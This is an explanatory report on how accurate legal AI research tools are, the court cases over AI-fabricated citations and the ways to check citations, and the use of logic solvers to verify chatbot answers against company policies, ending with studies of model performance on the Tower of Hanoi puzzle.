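*Hallucination-Free?*, by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, first appeared in 2024 and shaped this debate. They put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4 without retrieval, and marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The hallucination rate was about 17% for both LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, 33% for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool, and 43% for GPT-4.

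Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Practical Law, which lawyers use for guides and templates rather than case research. The researchers later got access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse than Practical Law. The company also said that its own tests, on the kinds of questions customers ask, showed about 90% accuracy. That figure and the study's could both be right, since the Stanford questions included some designed to mislead the tools, such as those with a false premise. LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of hallucination, which means that the links lead to real documents, but not necessarily that the documents support the answer.

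Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, summarise the finding by saying that retrieval reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. That conclusion has held up, but the percentages describe models that are now several generations old, so they should not be applied to tools on sale today.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, later compared AI with lawyers in *VLAIR* (2025). Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT with web search and to three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then marked all the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation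 10%.

The AI products scored 74–78% and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80%. The specialist tools averaged six points higher on sources. The exception was questions that needed the latest information, where searching the open web gave ChatGPT an advantage over tools restricted to their own databases.

The lawyers seem to have lost points largely because they wrote short answers that left out parts of the model answer. They had fewer scores of zero than the AI tools, and a client who relies on a single answer may care more about zeros, the mark for a missing or substantively wrong answer, than about completeness. Some of the zeros were technical, since Counsel Stack and Midpage gave no response to seven questions between them. Markers gave up to three points per answer and took some off for omissions, so the 80% for accuracy doesn't mean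 that one answer in five was wrong.

The choice of participants matters too. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one was a Vals AI customer. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes that Thomson Reuters had taken part in an earlier Vals report on other legal tasks. Neither it nor LexisNexis is among the participants in this one, so the test doesn't show whether the tools that Magesh and colleagues examined had improved.

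One question was a good test of whether the tools notice outdated law. It asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer listed three, with a warning that Colorado had repealed its law from 1 July 2025. None of the specialist tools mentioned Colorado or the repeal. The human lawyers scored only 55% on this question. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though ChatGPT's didn't drop.

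Some newer results are higher, but they are hard to compare. On Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a set of 262 expert-written questions on American immigration law, Claude Fable 5.1 led in late October 2026 with 75.44%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.14%. These scores are based on experts' marking schemes and don't show how many of the answers would have misled a client. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes a set of case-law problems that Harvey and a data company chose because leading models couldn't solve them, even with web search. Such a set is useful for tracking progress, but a low score on it is weak evidence of how a model would do on ordinary questions.

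### What web search does for citations

Unlike these scores, those in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) isolate the citations. The test has 950 questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Of the legal questions, 200 came from Magesh and colleagues. A model wrote the other 50 from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them. A typical legal question is whether a witness may testify that, the night before an alleged assault, the defendant spoke of going to visit his mother a thousand miles away.

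The model had to cite a source for its factual claims. A second model, playing the user, then asked two follow-up questions. For law, research and medicine, the researchers ran 100 conversations per model and sampled up to five claims from each answer, which gave up to 1,500 claims. A judging system looked up each source and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented packages and functions, and scored each answer as a whole.

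| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

Search greatly reduced the hallucination rate on research papers and medicine, but in law it helped Claude only moderately and GPT-5.2 not at all. GPT-5.2's rise from 33.5% to 35.6% is too small to be meaningful, since changing how long it reasoned moved its legal rate between 25.7% and 33.5% in no consistent direction. Fan and colleagues don't explain why search helped less in law. One likely reason is that bar-exam questions are about standard rules that models already know well, so there was less for search to fix. The open web may also be a worse place to look for court opinions than a legal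 database.

Claude's rates with search are similar in every subject, at 29–33%. Much of this remainder probably comes from the model misdescribing real sources, as it often did with research papers, and some may come from errors by the judge. On about 120 claims from research answers, the judge agreed with human markers 97% of the time about whether the reference was right, and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The two human markers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. The comparison included no legal claims, so the judge may be more or less accurate in law.

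Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation.

### Checking a citation

A lawyer checking the citations in a draft needs to find out whether each case exists, whether it says what the draft claims, and whether it is still good law, meaning that no later court or statute has undone it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tools for these checks. Hicks wrote it on behalf of the Free Law Project, an American non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

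The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the case exists. CourtListener's Citation Lookup takes a citation and opens the matching case. A version for programmers, released in 2024, checks all the citations in a brief at once against a database of more than 18 million and flags any it can't find. A flagged citation may be real but missing from the database, so a lawyer still has to check it. A program can also compare the case name in the draft with the name in the database, and search the opinion for any quoted words.

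A general web search is a worse test of whether a case is real, because invented cases also appear online. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, quotes a British tribunal judge who declined to name some apparently fake cases in a published decision because the judge feared that language models would pick them up and cite them again.

Checking by program whether the case supports the claim is much harder. Hicks's answer is to read the case carefully. A model can do a first pass, but if it disagreed with careful human readers as often as the judge in Fan and colleagues' test did, it would differ from them on about five of the forty citations. The human markers in that test took around ten hours to check some 120 claims, so forty would take more than three hours at the same pace. They were reading academic papers, and court opinions can be just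 as long.

You can't tell whether a cited case is still good law just by reading it. The *Chevron* opinion, for example, doesn't mention *Loper Bright*, which overruled it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. Commercial citators have existed for decades, but they require paid subscriptions. The Free Law Project is building a free one and is testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped to label.

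With a citator, this check is mostly lookup, and in that respect it is easier to automate than checking support. But a warning flag applies to a whole decision, while a brief relies on a particular point in it. In *Loper Bright*, for instance, the Supreme Court said it was not calling into question earlier rulings that had upheld specific agency actions under *Chevron*. A person still has to work out whether the point cited in the brief remains good law.

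| Check | What a program can do | What is left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation and compare the name | Find out whether an unmatched case is fake or just missing from the database |
| Does it say what the draft claims? | Match quotations exactly, and use a model for a fallible first pass | Read the case |
| Is it still good law? | Consult a citator | Decide whether the cited point survives |

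Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a cited authority must also apply in the relevant jurisdiction and have the legal status that the answer gives it, since a dissent or an agency's web page can't support the kind of claim that a statute can. They want tests of legal AI to score whether the authority supports the claim in all these respects. This might be useful because Vals AI's markers could give an answer that cited superseded law two points out of three for its sources, so a respectable average could hide a serious defect.

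None of these checks can find a case that the draft should have cited but didn't. Hicks reports that in Harvey's tests of briefs written by AI, even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings, conceded points the client didn't need to concede, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A citator would catch the last error. For the others, Hicks recommends a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

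### When people don't check

Courts hold whoever files a document responsible for its contents, so that person is the last verifier. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first famous failure, two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material. According to Hicks, it now has more than 2,000 entries from around the world. Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

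By 2026 most lawyers had heard that ChatGPT can invent cases, and some newer failures have more to do with confusion about what a tool checks. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (Brinsa) describes a Los Angeles lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. In August 2026 the homeowner's lawyers told the court they couldn't find cases State Farm had cited. State Farm's outside lawyers reviewed their own work and reported seven nonexistent cases across eight filings, along with wrong case names and quotations that the real decisions didn't contain. The lawyer who had used AI had used Irys, a product made for legal work. She said she had mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations.

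Irys's current documentation describes a citation check as a separate function that draws on a different database. It isn't clear which functions she had available. But a lookup program and a text search can catch the sort of errors her firm reported, so a simple automatic check would have helped more here than a general reminder to be careful. It would also have to run by default, since a lawyer who thinks a check has already happened has no reason to start one.

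A case in England shows the difference between checking that a cited case exists and checking that it supports the propositions attributed to it. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, cited a 2024 authority called *R v J* three times in its written record of a decision to continue a prosecution. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that both sides agreed no such decision exists. The prosecutor said the citation was an error for *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The defendant's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* didn't contain the legal propositions in the record.

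The High Court called this "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because the question was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and the judges rejected the criticisms of them. The prosecutor had cited a nonexistent case for principles that survived the challenge, which shows that a claim can be right without being grounded.

The judges didn't say how *R v J* got into the record, and no finding attributes it to AI. However, the CPS had admitted in July 2026 to putting cases invented by AI before the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that there were two invented cases. Those errors were discovered before the hearing and did not affect the judgment.

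Penalties can be severe. In August 2026 the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears cases against lawyers in England and Wales, struck a foreign lawyer off its register. Lee reports that the lawyer had used AI again after nonexistent cases were found in earlier work. The tribunal was also dealing with a separate criminal conviction, but said it would have imposed the same penalty for the AI use alone.

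Review fails because checking rarely turns up a fake. If each citation has a 0.5% chance of being fake, a reviewer will usually check a hundred or more before finding one, and will be tempted to stop. Yet a brief with forty such citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one fake. In the State Farm and *R v J* cases, the other side raised the problem. Opposing lawyers are good verifiers because they gain from finding a mistake and don't share the author's assumptions about the software, but they only see a document after someone has filed or disclosed it.

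### Counting cases without a denominator

Lee's tracker listed 76 confirmed and suspected British cases in early September 2026, and Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 by the end of October. This increase doesn't show that either the tools or the lawyers are getting worse.

The number of cases in such a list is roughly N × f × d, where N is the number of filings prepared with AI, f is the share of those that contain a fabricated citation, and d is the chance that somebody notices and a court writes about it. The 2,000 decisions in Charlotin's database are therefore consistent with error rates that differ by a factor of twenty. If courts recorded a fifth of the filings with fabrications, the decisions could come from a million filings, 1% of which contained a fabrication, or from 20 million, 0.05% of which did. The count can also go up while f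 goes down, if use of AI grows fast enough or if judges and opponents get better at spotting fakes.

The mix of errors in the lists is also misleading. Judges tend to mention when a cited case doesn't exist, because that is easy to prove and embarrassing to explain. They often don't comment when a real case doesn't quite support the argument, because that looks like ordinary bad lawyering, although Fan and colleagues' results suggest that this error is far more common.

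Researchers could estimate how often citations fail by running every citation in a random sample of court filings through a lookup program, then checking the unmatched ones by hand. To find the rate for AI-assisted work, they would also need to know which filings were prepared with AI, which many lawyers would not want to disclose. Running the same program on filings from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would at least show how many citations fail for older reasons, such as typing errors.

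## Company rules translated into logic

A program can confirm that a quotation in a legal brief is genuine, but a person still has to decide whether the source supports the claim. When rules are as definite as those in Ana's handbook, a program can make part of that decision, provided the rules are first translated into formulas. In systems that do this, a language model writes the formulas, and a program called a solver works out what follows from them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one such system, Automated Reasoning checks, which companies use to test a chatbot's answers against a policy document.

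### What a solver does

A satisfiability solver takes a set of formulas and looks for variable values that make them all true at once. It returns one such set of values if it finds one, or "unsatisfiable" if none exist. The solver tries a value, works out what that value forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, which usually lets it rule out many combinations without trying each one. A basic solver handles only true-or-false variables. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Z3, also handles arithmetic, so it can work with months and amounts of money.

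For the leave rules, let m be an employee's months of service on 31 December and let d be the number of unused days. P means the employee is on probation on that date, and C means the employee may carry over all the unused days.

| Rule in words | Formula | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who are not on probation may carry over up to five days | (¬P ∧ d ≤ 5) → C | If not P and d is at most 5, then C |
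| Employees on probation may not carry any over | P → ¬C | If P, then not C |
| Probation lasts six months | P ↔ m < 6 | P exactly when m is below 6 |

Suppose a chatbot answers that Ana joined on 1 September and has four days left, so Ana may carry them over. A model translates this into two premises, m = 4 and d = 4, and a claim, C. The solver adds all three to the rules. Because m is below 6, P must be true, so C must be false. No values satisfy the rules, the premises and the claim together, so the answer is invalid.

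If the chatbot had answered no, the claim would be ¬C. To prove it, the solver adds the opposite, C, and reaches the same contradiction. The answer is valid because it cannot be false if the rules and premises hold.

Now suppose the chatbot answers that Ben has four days left and may carry them over. The premises give d but not m, Ben's length of service. The solver finds that the claim is true if m = 8 and false if m = 4, so the verdict is undetermined, and the two scenarios show which fact is missing.

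A solver also has to check that the premises are consistent with the rules. If the translation includes both that Ana has four months' service and that she is off probation, it contradicts the rules, and the solver could then prove any claim.

### From Logic-LM to Amazon's system

According to *CPUNeSy* (2026), three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, established the pattern in which a model translates statements into logic and a solver reasons over them. How much this helps depends on how well the model translates. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues reran Logic-LM on logic puzzles for *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026). With Qwen3-30B, Logic-LM solved 83% of the puzzles, compared with 71% for the model alone. With a much smaller model from the same family, it solved 44%, while that model solved 66% alone.

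*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a tool, LogicGuide, to constrain the model while it is writing. The model first writes its assumptions as formulas. When it starts a formal inference, LogicGuide works out every valid next step and limits the model to those. This raised the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 13B by up to 35% on short reasoning problems. It also made the models much less likely to follow common sense instead of the stated rules, such as a rule that every composite number is prime. That would help with a handbook whose rules are unusual. But LogicGuide certifies only the inferences, not whether the formulas match the text.

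*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them at AWS) describes Amazon's system, which translates the policy once, in advance. A model goes through the document in pieces, defining variables and writing rules that use them. The software merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. Staff can then read the rules in structured English, try them on sample questions and correct them. There can be a lot to read, since one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

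When the chatbot answers a question, three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and claims. The solver compares the translations and tests each claim against the rules. The result can be Valid, Invalid, Satisfiable (Amazon's term for undetermined) or Impossible (the premises contradict the rules). The system gives no verdict if the translations disagree, the text is too long, or none of the policy's variables fit the text.

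An and colleagues describe a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax on the final expense brings their total to $35.75. Visitors can pay up to half the fee in credits, which are sold in blocks of five at 60 cents per dollar of value. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved this answer because they assumed that the smaller discount made credits a bad deal. The solver found that buying 15 credits lowers the total to $35.34, so the senior does have enough.

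Its verdict was Satisfiable rather than Invalid, because the formulas don't specify whether the visitor buys credits. That verdict is too lenient, since someone who asks whether they can get in wants to know if there is any way to do it, and buying credits is one.

### What the 99% measures

In August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the 99% figure in June 2026. An and colleagues report above 99% on a narrower measure they call soundness, which is one minus the share of all checked answers that were wrongly approved.

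The researchers built their test from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions whose answers often depend on conditions in a document. They made faulty answers by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions, and included some questions that the documents don't answer. This gave 377 right answers and 186 faulty ones. Using policy formulas that no person had corrected, the system checked each answer three times, making 1,689 decisions.

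The system approved 179 of 1,689 answers, 10 of them wrongly. Those 10 were 0.6% of all the answers, so its soundness was 99.4%. But 5.6% of the approvals were wrong, and the system approved only 14.9% of the right answers. If every answer it didn't approve counts as a rejection, its accuracy was 42.4%.

Soundness in this sense depends heavily on how many of the answers are wrong. A checker that approved everything would score 67% on this test, but 99% on answers from a chatbot that is right 99% of the time. One that approved nothing would always score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its score by abstaining, and they also report the share of right answers approved. The false acceptance rate, 10 of 558 or 1.8%, is more useful to a buyer because it doesn't depend on how often the chatbot is wrong.

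The main results don't separate answers the solver proved wrong from those it couldn't decide. Together, these 1,510 unapproved answers make up 89% of the total, and 962 of them were right. The solver should seldom prove a right answer wrong, so probably at least half of all answers ended without a definite verdict.

An and colleagues ran other checkers on the same data, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning and no solver.

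| Checker | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three agreeing translations | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Logic-LM | 18.6% | 5.9% | 13.6% |
| LINC | 6.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

Amazon's system has a low false acceptance rate in large part because it approves so few answers. If a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and these rates carry over, about 0.6% of the answers Amazon's system approves would be wrong, compared with 0.8% of those Claude approves. But Amazon's system would approve only 14% of all answers, while Claude would approve 53%. A firm that passes unapproved answers to its staff would therefore give them nearly twice as much work by using Amazon's system, for a small gain in safety.

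The solver has a clearer advantage when a model keeps revising an answer until the checker accepts it. The test included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's system approved an answer to one of them, a panel of three model judges approved answers to nine, and three other model-based checkers approved answers to all 14. The solver's feedback can also make answers more complete. On policies from six businesses, corrected with human help, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

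Correcting the formulas helps too. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised the share of right answers the system approved from 25% to 45.5%, and it approved none of the 18 wrong ones. The test was small, though, and a system that approves 15% of wrong answers would still approve none of 18 about one time in 20. Also, only about a third of the test questions were new to the people making the corrections.

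There seems to be no independent measurement of the service, and the test data isn't public. The nearest thing is a demonstration by a consultancy, tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025), which invented a firm that insures people against mythical creatures. Its policy covers at most 50 zombies. The service approved the answer that 51 zombies aren't covered in one run, and in another it found the same exchange too ambiguous to judge. (The printed questions differ by a typing error, "held" for "hold", which may have mattered.)

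### The formalisation gap

The third leave rule shows how a translation can go wrong without anyone noticing. "Probation lasts six months" became P ↔ m < 6, which means that nobody is on probation after six months. If managers can extend probation, the formula should be the weaker m < 6 → P, which allows probation to continue past six months. For someone with eight months' service and four days left, "yes" is valid under the first formula and undetermined under the second. Both formulas give the same result for Ana, so a firm that tested only her case would miss the difference.

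In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, several of them at AWS, looked for translations with this kind of hidden difference. Of 950 model-written translations, 260 led the solver to the same verdict as a reference translation but were not logically equivalent to it. Some of the 260 may be reasonable readings of the text, because the reference is only one way to understand it.

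Ordinary sentences often have several readings. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate translation into logic. "Every student read a book", for example, may or may not mean that they all read the same one. The park policy is also ambiguous, and whether the senior can get in depends on the reading. Its formulas apply the 10% tax to what the visitor spends, which is $32.13 after credits. If "final expense" instead means the full admission fee of $38.13, part of which the visitor pays in credits, the tax is $3.81 and the total after credits is $35.94. On that reading, the chatbot was right that the senior can't get in.

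Exceptions cause trouble when they appear far from the rule they modify. Ryanair's policy begins by refusing a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later grants one to passengers whom the airline refused to board. A human reader takes the later passage as an exception. The automatic translation turned both into strict rules, which contradicted each other when a passenger was denied boarding. The solver at least exposed the mistake by returning Impossible and listing the two rules.

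Other assumptions are so obvious that nobody writes them down. Ana's handbook has no rule against carrying leave into a year when the employee no longer works there. If someone with two years' service resigns on 31 December with four days left, the solver will prove from the three formulas that this person may carry the days over, because the formulas have no variable for resigning.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) reports a large effect from unstated assumptions. On a test of whether conclusions follow from everyday factual statements, GPT-4o scored 81.8% when it reasoned in words and 27.4% when it had to translate the statements into a logic programming language. The score was lower partly because the programs left out links that a reader supplies without thinking.

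Companies can improve accuracy by adding explicit decision conditions to vague rules. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of contract review, this raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. But if the original wording is vague, choosing the conditions means making policy, so someone with the authority to do that should approve them.

### Translating more than once

One defence is to translate the same text several times and have the solver compare the results. To test whether two formulas are equivalent, the solver looks for a case where one is true and the other is false. For the two probation rules, it would find m = 8 with P true, which the weaker version allows and the stronger one forbids. Someone can then decide which version the firm intended.

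If three translators each made a particular error 5% of the time, independently of one another, all three would make it together about once in 8,000 attempts. Requiring three translations to agree gave Amazon a much smaller gain, cutting the false acceptance rate from 4.8% to 1.8%, and it nearly halved the share of right answers approved. Models with similar training probably interpret an unclear phrase in the same way. Amazon's three models also translate only the answer, and the solver tests all their translations against a single set of policy formulas, so agreement between them can't reveal an error in those formulas.

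Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett tested round-trip translation in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026). A model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule, and then translates that English into logic again. The solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 produced equivalent formulas 45–67% of the time before any repair, depending on the model and the legal code.

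When the two formulas disagreed, the translation was often still faithful to the law. A human judge found that 8 of the 11 formulas that failed the check were faithful, compared with 13 of the 14 that passed. The two formulas can also agree when both are wrong. If the first translation drops a condition, an accurate description of that formula will omit the condition too, and so will the final formula.

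Singh and colleagues measured how well such checks separate faithful translations from unfaithful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among five translations scored 0.86. A round-trip check scored only 0.58, on a somewhat different set. A model they trained to spot unfaithful translations scored 0.96.

Clark and Katz check the model's formula without using a second model. They use a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand to generate the possible readings of a sentence, and the solver accepts the formula if it is equivalent to one of them. The method abstains when the grammar can't handle a sentence, but the verdicts it gave were almost perfectly accurate. Its errors should have little in common with a language model's, so its agreement is much stronger evidence that the formula is right than a second model's would be. However, three of the four test sets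 were established reasoning benchmarks, whose sentences are generally simpler than those in a company policy, so the method might abstain far more often on a real handbook.

### Does a solver guarantee the right answer?

AWS's launch announcement promised "provable assurance" against hallucinations. For a Valid verdict to guarantee that an employee ends up with the right answer, all of the following have to be true:

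1. The document contains the firm's current rules. The solver has no way to check this.
2. The policy formulas mean what the document means. People can check them, but the work is slow and some of the wording has no single meaning.
3. The formulas for the answer capture everything that matters in it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that they may not. Its example is a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The service may find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.
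4. The solver reasons correctly. There is good reason to believe this, because solvers are mature programs and Amazon's system returns the rules behind a Valid verdict, so another program can repeat the proof.
5. The chatbot's harness acts on the verdict. Amazon's service only reports its findings, and the customer's software has to decide whether to block or rewrite the answer.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the reasoning from formulas to verdict. The ten wrong approvals in Amazon's test probably came from translation errors, since the solver is very unlikely to have made a logical mistake.

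This is still useful because it removes nearly all counting errors, like the one that made September to December six months, provided the translation leaves the counting to the solver. It also turns each interpretation of the policy into a rule that staff can read. Once they correct the probation rule, the correction applies to every later answer, whereas a model that rereads the handbook for each question may repeat the mistake.

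### Do stronger models still gain from solvers?

Most of the evidence comes from zebra puzzles, in which clues such as "the cat's owner lives next to the doctor" determine who lives in which house and what they own. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 10^17 possible arrangements, so these puzzles suit a solver well. He and Wang found that GPT-4o solved 71.7% of the puzzles in the ZebraLogic set when it wrote a program for a solver, compared with 28.2% when it reasoned in words. GPT-4o did better without the solver on simple arithmetic problems, which require little search.

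Newer small models also benefit from a solver. In tests by Skaisgiris and colleagues, a solver raised Qwen3-30B's score on ZebraLogic from 70.9% to 95%, and on the largest puzzles from 6.5% to 88.5%. These results overstate the solver's benefit, because the tests limited unaided answers to 4,096 tokens, too few for a model to work through a large puzzle in writing. Under this limit, the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length scored only 35.5% unaided. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, reached 91.7% on the public leaderboard without a solver. The best small model with a solver reached 97.9%, beating this stronger model by only about six points.

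On a harder set with up to eight houses and ten attributes, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b solved 85% of the puzzles with the solver. Without it, the model ran out of its roughly 30,000 tokens on every puzzle before giving an answer. None of these studies compares a leading model from late 2026 with and without a solver. Such a model would probably need a solver much less on ordinary zebra puzzles, though at some puzzle size, searching for the answer in text must become slower and less reliable than running a program.

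Puzzles also make translation easier to check. Each has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none or several, a clue has been mistranslated and the model can try again. This check doesn't work for a staff handbook, since good rules leave many cases open.

Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, try to improve translation through training. They reward a model for the right answer and for formulas that a solver finds equivalent to the correct ones. They penalise a wrong answer but not "I don't know". They report substantial improvement, including on kinds of puzzle that weren't in the training data. The method needs the correct formulas for every training problem. Researchers can generate these along with a puzzle, but for a handbook somebody has to write them by hand.

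Company rules seldom require a search through 10^17 possibilities. When a strong model gets a question about leave wrong, it is more likely to have misread a rule or missed an exception than to have lost track of the combinations, and it could make the same mistake when writing formulas. Solvers will therefore probably stop improving accuracy on company rules sooner than on large puzzles, though a firm that has to justify its decisions may still want the list of rules behind each one.

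## Puzzles with fixed rules: Tower of Hanoi and planning

Puzzles mostly avoid the vague wording that often makes company rules hard to translate into logic. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg under three rules: move one disk at a time, take only the top disk from a peg, and never put a disk on a smaller one. These rules fit in a short prompt, so missing or unclear rules can't explain a failure. A simple program called a simulator can follow the moves and find the first illegal one.

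*BeyondBench* (2025) describes how Qwen3-4B, a very small model, failed the puzzle with seven disks. At move 23 it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made invalid moves for another 40 steps, then reported at move 63 that all the disks had reached the last peg. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, so this could not be true.

### Why n disks need 2^n − 1 moves

The largest disk can move only when nothing is on top of it and the peg it is going to is empty. At that moment, the other n − 1 disks must all be on the remaining peg. Any solution therefore has to move the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then T(1) = 1 and

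T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1.

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, ten need 1,023 and twenty need 1,048,575. Adding disks doesn't change the rules or make any single move much harder, so the puzzle shows how length alone affects a model's accuracy.

### Apple's experiment

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to argue, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, that reasoning models have a basic weakness. They could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal solution, even one longer than necessary.

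Claude with reasoning was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and a little beyond that they solved nothing. DeepSeek-R1, for example, succeeded in 18% of its attempts with eight disks before collapsing at nine. The first illegal move usually came early, at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard, although they had plenty of tokens left.

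The researchers then put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same point, although the researchers had expected the procedure to help, since following one should take much less work than inventing one. They concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, the model must get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Models mostly failed with only three pairs, a version that takes 11 crossings, and Claude typically broke a rule by the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer worked examples of this puzzle, so models may have seen few in training.

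### What the critics got right

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Claude Opus wrote most of it, and according to The Decoder, Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors. Some of its objections were still good, and other researchers have since tested them.

Lawsen was right about River Crossing. Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles have no solution, but Apple had counted them as failures by the models. Apple dropped them from a revised version of the paper, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs.

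In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the river-crossing puzzle using only solvable cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four. This case is easy despite its size, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, and no actor ever has to leave their agent. The solution repeats this pattern for 197 crossings. The model did much worse with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work.

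Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and even one for twelve disks fits within 64,000. Lawsen argues that models stop before reaching the token limit, and quotes an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move at step 40.

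Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the puzzle and never ran out.

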